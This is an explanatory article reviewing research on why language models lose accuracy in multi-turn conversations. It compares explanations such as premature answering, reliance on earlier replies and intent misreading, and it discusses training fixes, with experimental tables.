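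Anthropic found that the safety instructions in the system prompt of its claude.ai app improved the model's handling of harmful requests. A tester who calls the model directly, without those instructions, may therefore see less safe behavior than people see in the app.

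## Why behaviour changes over turns

Researchers have proposed several reasons why models do worse when a task is split across several messages than when it comes in one. The snowball problem illustrates six of them, and each implies a testable prediction.

| Explanation | How it could spoil the snowball answer | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Answering too early | The model says three hours before it hears about the melting | Models that wait do no better |
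| Relying on an earlier wrong answer | It adjusts the three hours instead of starting again | Removing the old answer changes nothing |
| Neglecting middle turns | It uses the first and last messages but loses the rate of 20 an hour | Repeating every detail doesn't help |
| Long replies that add assumptions | It supposes that Jay's sister helps, then treats this as a fact | Short and long replies lead to equally good answers |
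| Growing context length | The input has become too long to use well | Meaningless text of the same length does no harm |
| Training mostly on single messages | It treats every message as a complete request | Extra single-turn training helps just as much as multi-turn training |

Laban and colleagues support the first four explanations with patterns in their simulated conversations. These patterns show which conversations went badly but not why. Experiments that change one part of a conversation are better evidence of cause.

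### Answering too early

A model trained to be helpful tends to answer what the user asks, even when details are missing, and it fills the gaps with guesses. In four of the six sharded tasks, models nearly always attempted an answer at the first turn. Only maths and Python functions had enough variation to compare early answers with late ones:

| When the first answer attempt came | Average score |
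|---|---|
| First fifth of the conversation | 30.9 |
| Second fifth | 40.5 |
| Third fifth | 51.7 |
| Fourth fifth | 60.4 |
| Last fifth | 64.4 |

All 15 models scored higher when they made their first attempt in the last fifth of the conversation than in the first fifth, even though a model that answers early can try again later. But the early and late groups contain different problems. Models may wait more often on maths, where their sharded scores were higher anyway, or on problems that are easy once they have the details.

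Making a model wait is a more direct test. Chen and colleagues added a system message telling five small open models not to answer until the user had stated every value needed. Scores on sharded maths problems rose by about 7 points for OLMo 2 13B and Phi-4 but fell by 5 to 13 points for the other three. When GPT-4o-mini controlled at each turn whether the model could answer, all five scored lower.

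These results don't rule out early answering as a cause of the loss, because waiting can also lower scores. Even without an instruction to wait, Llama 3.1 8B made no attempt to answer after the user had revealed everything in 22.2% of conversations, compared with only 5.0% for Qwen2.5 7B. If Llama had solved those problems as often as it does in the concatenated form, its score would have been about 16 points higher, which is more than half of its 27-point loss. Those problems may be harder than average, so 16 points is probably too high. Still, some small models seem to lose a lot by never answering.

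### Long replies

Long replies leave more room for assumptions, which the model may later confuse with what the user said. To test this, Laban and colleagues sorted the ten runs of each instruction by the average length of the model's replies. Across the six tasks, the two runs with the shortest replies scored 40.7 on average, and the two with the longest scored 35.6. The difference was larger for Python functions (55.3 and 42.5) and database queries (43.8 and 31.3). For API calls, the runs with the longest replies scored higher (50.8, compared with 41.5 for the shortest).

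Each comparison involves one model and one instruction, so differences in difficulty can't explain the pattern. But length may be a symptom rather than a cause. A clarifying question is short and a full answer is long, so runs with long replies may be the ones where the model answered too early. A model may also write more once a conversation has gone wrong.

Huang and colleagues came closer to testing the effect of length. They replaced each earlier reply in real conversations with a one-sentence summary. An LLM judge often preferred the next reply to one written with the full history, and the replies written from summaries were about 25% shorter. But a summary removes mistakes as well as words, so the improvement may not come from the shorter history.

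### Relying on an earlier answer

If a model edits its old answer instead of starting again, parts of its early guesses may survive in the final version. Correct answers were longer in Laban and colleagues' sharded conversations than in the full form, which suggests that this happens. Python functions averaged 850 characters, compared with 668 in the full form, and database queries averaged 129, compared with 113. The models probably solved the easier problems in the sharded form, and those need less code, so the true difference may be larger.

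To test whether a model's earlier replies cause failures, Li and colleagues took finished sharded conversations from five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. They kept the user's messages, replaced every reply before the last with "Acknowledged", and had the model write its last reply again. Across 2,973 conversations, the average score rose from 55.0 to 57.7. The models had scored about 19 points lower on average in the sharded form than in the full form, so removing their earlier replies recovered about a seventh of the loss.

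That small average combines large gains and large losses. Scores rose by 22.3 points on API calls but fell by 13.3 on Python functions, perhaps because an earlier draft of a program is often worth keeping. DeepSeek V3.2's overall score fell by 14.9 points. On the pass-or-fail tasks, the change turned 303 of 595 failed conversations into successes and 195 of 1,329 successful ones into failures.

Some failures would have disappeared if the model had tried again. As a control, Li and colleagues had Qwen3-14B rewrite its last reply in 40 conversations with the history unchanged. Replacing the earlier replies gave scores 35.8 points higher than this control, so a second try alone can't explain the benefit. However, the researchers had chosen conversations that had gone badly, which had the most room for improvement.

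To find which replies caused the failures, they then took 237 conversations that had gone wrong, replaced one reply at a time, and let the model rewrite everything after it. At least one replacement improved the score in 151 of the conversations (63.7%). In 100 of those, replacing any one of several replies improved it, which doesn't fit the idea that a conversation usually fails at a single wrong turn. Replies near the end were no more harmful than earlier ones.

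The 63.7% is probably too high an estimate of how often a reply was to blame, because each conversation had about six replacements to try and a rerun can succeed by luck. In a check on Qwen3-14B, 57 of 219 replacements did better than reruns with no replacement, 35 did worse and 127 made no difference.

*The Cost of Conversation* (2026) found that deleting earlier replies helped more consistently in models that answer questions about videos, raising the accuracy of all six models by 2.4 to 12.1 points. Wrong earlier replies made later answers more likely to repeat the same mistakes.

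This also happens with ordinary requests. Huang and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 check 729 replies that GPT-5.2 wrote in logged conversations, and it flagged about 14% for wrongly carrying something over from an earlier reply. Most often, the new reply kept the content or style of the old one despite a new instruction. In an example from a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, the user asked the model to reflect on some code, and it wrote another version of the code instead.

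### Losing track of what the user said

The evidence that models neglect middle turns comes from the summary task, where the user adds documents at each turn and the model updates its summary. In summaries written at the eighth turn, 20% of citations were to documents from that turn, but only 8% each were to documents from the second and third turns. An even spread would give each turn about 12%. Models also tend to neglect the middle of a long single message, so the cause may be the position of the documents rather than the conversation.

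If models lose track of details, repeating them should help. Laban and colleagues tried this in two ways on the four pass-or-fail tasks:

| Form | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| Concatenated | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| Sharded | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| Sharded, with all details so far repeated at every turn | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| Sharded, with an extra final message repeating everything | 66.5 | 76.6 |

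Repeating the details at every turn is the cleaner test of forgetting, because the number of turns stays the same. By the last turn, the user's message contains every detail, so the model has nothing to remember. GPT-4o recovered only 6 of the 34 points it had lost, and GPT-4o-mini recovered 11 of 36, so forgetting the details can't be the main cause of the drop.

The extra final message also gives the model another attempt, but its result helps show how much harm the earlier conversation does. GPT-4o fails 40.9% of tasks in the ordinary sharded form. If the conversations went the same way until the extra message, that message corrected 43% of these failures (17.5 of the 40.9 percentage points).

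GPT-4o fails only 9.1% of the time when it receives much the same message in a new conversation (the concatenated form). Even if all of those failures were among the 40.9% of cases that failed earlier, a fresh start would solve (40.9 − 9.1) ÷ 40.9, or 78%, of that group. A complete request thus works much less well at the end of a failed conversation than at the start of a new one. Since the request contains all the necessary information, something in the earlier conversation must be interfering.

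A test of memory software supports the same conclusion. Liu and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini with Mem0, a system that stores facts from a conversation and retrieves them when they seem relevant. The model's average score on sharded tasks, whose instructions are split across turns, rose only from 53.6% to 56.5%. Summarising the conversation instead raised it to 54.7%.

### Length and chance

Li and colleagues tested whether deleting old replies helps only because it shortens the input. They replaced each reply with "Acknowledged", repeated until it was as long as the original. On 264 conversations, this raised scores by 6.8 points and the short version raised them by 6.9, so the harm must have come from the replies' content rather than their length. They matched length in words, which only approximately matches it in tokens.

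Deleting old replies also moves the remaining messages to new positions in the input, which can affect how a model processes them. *The Cost of Conversation* rules out this shift as the explanation for the gain in accuracy. When the researchers hid the old replies from five open models but kept everything else in place, accuracy still rose by 2.2 to 12.6 points.

Huang and colleagues replaced old replies with unrelated text of the same length, such as Wikipedia passages, and all 96 of the carried-over mistakes they tested disappeared. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model can't copy a mistake that is no longer there. They also checked only for copying, so they would have missed any other errors the unrelated text caused.

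These experiments show that length isn't needed to explain the losses in short conversations, but none of them shows that length is harmless in conversations of 50 turns or more.

Chance is another possible cause. A setting called temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words. At zero, it nearly always takes the most probable next token. Laban and colleagues tested whether this would make results more consistent, using unreliability, the gap between good and bad runs. The full form has no simulated user. In the second row, the user simulator's temperature is 1:

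| Form | GPT-4o-mini at temperature 1 | At 0 | GPT-4o at temperature 1 | At 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 16.0 | 6.8 | 17.8 | 2.8 |
| Sharded | 49.8 | 51.0 | 41.0 | 31.8 |
| Sharded, user simulator at 0 | 38.5 | 30.5 | 35.8 | 29.7 |

Lowering the temperature removed most of the inconsistency in the full form but left much of it in the sharded form, so random word choice by the tested model is only a small part of the problem. Even at a temperature of zero, commercial models don't always produce identical text, and a small difference in an early reply can lead the simulator to reveal a different detail next. The results cover only unreliability, so they don't show whether a lower temperature raised average scores.

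### What happens inside the model

Researchers can also look for signs of trouble in a model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes as it reads. Liang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry of Divergence*, recorded the hidden state hₜ at the end of each user message. The change from one turn to the next is vₜ = hₜ − hₜ₋₁, and they compared the directions of successive changes:

κₜ = (vₜ · vₜ₋₁) ÷ (‖vₜ‖ × ‖vₜ₋₁‖).

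A value of 1 means the hidden state kept moving in the same direction, and −1 means it reversed. On sharded maths and coding and two customer service tasks, failed conversations had average values 0.03 to 0.15 lower than successful ones in all six combinations of task and model.

The signal appears before the conversation ends, so it could serve as a warning. But it doesn't show that reversals cause failures. Users may write different messages when a conversation is going badly, and those messages would also change the hidden states.

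Liang and colleagues then used such signals to decide when two Qwen3 models should reason before acting on τ-bench, the customer service test. The average success rate rose from 24.1% with no reasoning to 39.6%. Most of that gain didn't require the signals, because reasoning at only the first two turns gave about 35%. The 39.6% figure also uses whichever of two signals performed better in each setting.

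One of those signals measures how quickly the hidden states spread out. It triggered reasoning when the spread was growing fast, even though the researchers had found fast growth to be more typical of successful conversations, and it still averaged about 38%. The improvement is therefore weak evidence that the signals detect what causes failure.

Li and colleagues examined the internal activity of Qwen3-14B and found no single pattern. Within the same conversation, replacing a harmful reply changed later hidden states more than replacing a harmless one. But the model's attention to a reply did not predict whether replacing it would help, and other measures did so only for some tasks.

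### Whether the model misreads the user's intent

Liu and colleagues offered a rival account in February 2026. They argue that a model in a sharded conversation can still do the task but has misunderstood which task the user wants. Let C be the conversation so far, I a possible intent and R a reply. They divide the chance of a reply into two parts:

P(R | C) = Σ P(R | I) × P(I | C),

where the sum covers all possible intents. P(I | C) is the model's inference about what the user wants, and P(R | I) is how it carries out that task. Suppose a model solves clearly stated problems 95% of the time but identifies the right problem only 60% of the time. If misunderstanding the problem always leads to a wrong answer, it will succeed in 0.95 × 0.60, or 57%, of conversations.

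People differ in how they leave out details, and according to Liu and colleagues, a model fills in the missing details with what an average user would mean. A larger model only learns more about the average user. They conclude that neither scale nor better training can remove the mismatch between the model's assumptions and what an individual means without information about that individual.

As evidence, they point out that the relative loss in the original sharding experiment was similar for strong and weak models. They put the loss at about 60%, but it was about 40%, and 60% is roughly the share of performance that models kept. This similarity is compatible with their theory, but it would also fit any other weakness the models share.

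Their remedy is a mediator, a language model that reads the conversation and rewrites it as one complete request. The assistant then answers the rewritten request. The mediator follows rules that another model derived from a few examples, each pairing a failed conversation with the original instruction. These are the average results on the pass-or-fail tasks:

| Model | Full | Sharded | With mediator | Share of loss recovered |
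|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9 | 53.6 | 73.9 | 61% |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.1 | 48.5 | 72.6 | 57% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 94.7 | 60.8 | 81.9 | 62% |

Uncertainty about the user's intent can explain why the first answer is wrong, since no model can know that Jay's snowballs melt before the user mentions it. It can't explain why the last answer is wrong, because by then the user has supplied every detail. Those details are enough to solve the problem without any knowledge of the user's habits, as GPT-4o scores 90.9% when it receives them in concatenated form. Liu and colleagues themselves acknowledge that the model usually has the facts and say that it fails to work out how to apply them.

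The mediator's success doesn't establish why behaviour changes over turns, because the mediator both states the request in full and removes the assistant's earlier replies. One of its rules is to collect details only from the user and ignore the AI's responses.

A clear statement of the user's intent helps, but it seems to work best when the old replies are removed. GPT-4o-mini scored 66.5% when everything was stated in full but the old replies were kept, even with an extra attempt. It scored 84.4% when the user's messages were joined in a new conversation, with no attempt to interpret them. That is higher than the 73.9% it scored with the mediator, although the two studies used slightly different versions of the tasks.

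A narrower version of the theory is more convincing. The simulated user never says that an answer is wrong, so the model may treat each added detail as approval of its previous answer. A tester could check this by having the user reject the answer before adding the detail, with everything else unchanged.

### Training on whole conversations

There is now direct evidence that training can close the gap. In May 2026, Chen and colleagues trained their five open models on sharded maths problems, using each model's own single-turn answers as the standard to match.

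The training has two stages. In the first, the model learns from example conversations to wait or ask for details while information is missing, then answer once it is complete. The second stage is self-distillation, in which one version of a model learns from another. The teacher is the original model, which sees the whole problem in one message. The student, the version being trained, gets the same details over several turns, with its own earlier replies in the history.

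At each token of the final answer, the training reduces the difference between the two versions' predictions. If p is the teacher's set of probabilities for the next token and q is the student's, the quantity to reduce is the average over the answer of

D(p, q) = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m), with m = ½ (p + q).

KL is a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, so D is zero when the teacher and student agree exactly. The student learns to answer after a conversation as it would have answered a single message. These are the results on new maths problems:

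| Model | Concatenated, before training | Sharded, before | Sharded, after | After, as a share of the concatenated score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60.2 | 39.2 | 60.4 | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.5 | 44.7 | 71.7 | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.0 | 58.9 | 78.7 | 93% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 82.2 | 54.4 | 77.1 | 94% |
| Phi-4 14B | 89.4 | 61.2 | 82.4 | 92% |

The models didn't get bigger or learn anything about individual users, so better training can close most of the gap on these problems. The results are weaker evidence about scale, though GPT-5.2's large loss fits the claim that scale alone isn't enough.

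The separate stages also test two of the earlier explanations. Llama 3.1 8B scored 55.6% after the first stage, so learning when to answer recovered about two fifths of its loss. Adding the second stage raised the score to 60.0% with prewritten earlier replies and to 71.7% with the model's own. Learning when to answer therefore helps, but the model also needs training to give the right answer after its own earlier replies.

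The training and test conversations had the same format, so a model might learn to handle sharded problems without getting better at conversation in general. Two checks are encouraging. After extra training on final answers, with at most 201 examples per task, the models also recovered most of their losses on database queries and API calls. When the simulated user gave false numbers and corrected them later, Llama 3.1 8B scored 69.5% on 20 problems, compared with 71.0% on the same problems without the false numbers.

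The smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, saw its score on the concatenated form fall from 60.2% to 52.6%, so part of its apparent recovery came with a loss of single-turn ability. The other four models changed by 4.4 points or less in single-turn tests.

These results show that training can reduce the loss but not that a shortage of multi-turn data caused it. Graf and colleagues tested that idea by adding multi-turn conversations to the training of Olmo 3 7B. They did this in supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to reproduce example replies, and in preference tuning, where it learns from pairs of better and worse replies. The first column of results is from TurnWiseEval's self mode, where 50% means no difference:

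| Training | Against itself alone (%) | Instruction following, IFEval | Knowledge, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference tuning, no multi-turn data | 35.0 | 82.6 | 68.0 |
| With 10,000 multi-turn conversations added | 41.2 | 81.5 | 68.3 |
| Original supervised fine-tuning | 30.1 | 81.3 | 66.7 |
| With 10,000 multi-turn conversations added | 42.9 | 76.7 | 61.4 |

Adding the conversations to preference tuning raised the score by 6.2 points with little change in single-turn ability. Supervised fine-tuning raised it by 12.8 points but lowered both single-turn scores by about 5 points. Graf and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning depends more on the quality of the example replies, which other models had written.

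They say that multi-turn data is vital, but one of their controls casts doubt on this. They trained on a similar set of 10,000 conversations, each cut to a single turn. In preference tuning, the score rose from 35.0% to 38.9% with the shortened conversations and to 40.9% with the full ones, so about two thirds of the improvement came from more chat data of any kind. In supervised fine-tuning, the share was more than four fifths.

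The result for supervised fine-tuning is different when the replies are compared with GPT-4's. On this measure, the model's score in conversation rose from 10.0% to 16.9% with the shortened data and to 20.7% with the full conversations, so the extra turns accounted for over a third of the gain. The extra turns made almost no difference in preference tuning, where the scores were 38.6% and 38.7%. Each evaluation was run once, so this is only modest evidence that a shortage of multi-turn training data causes the loss.
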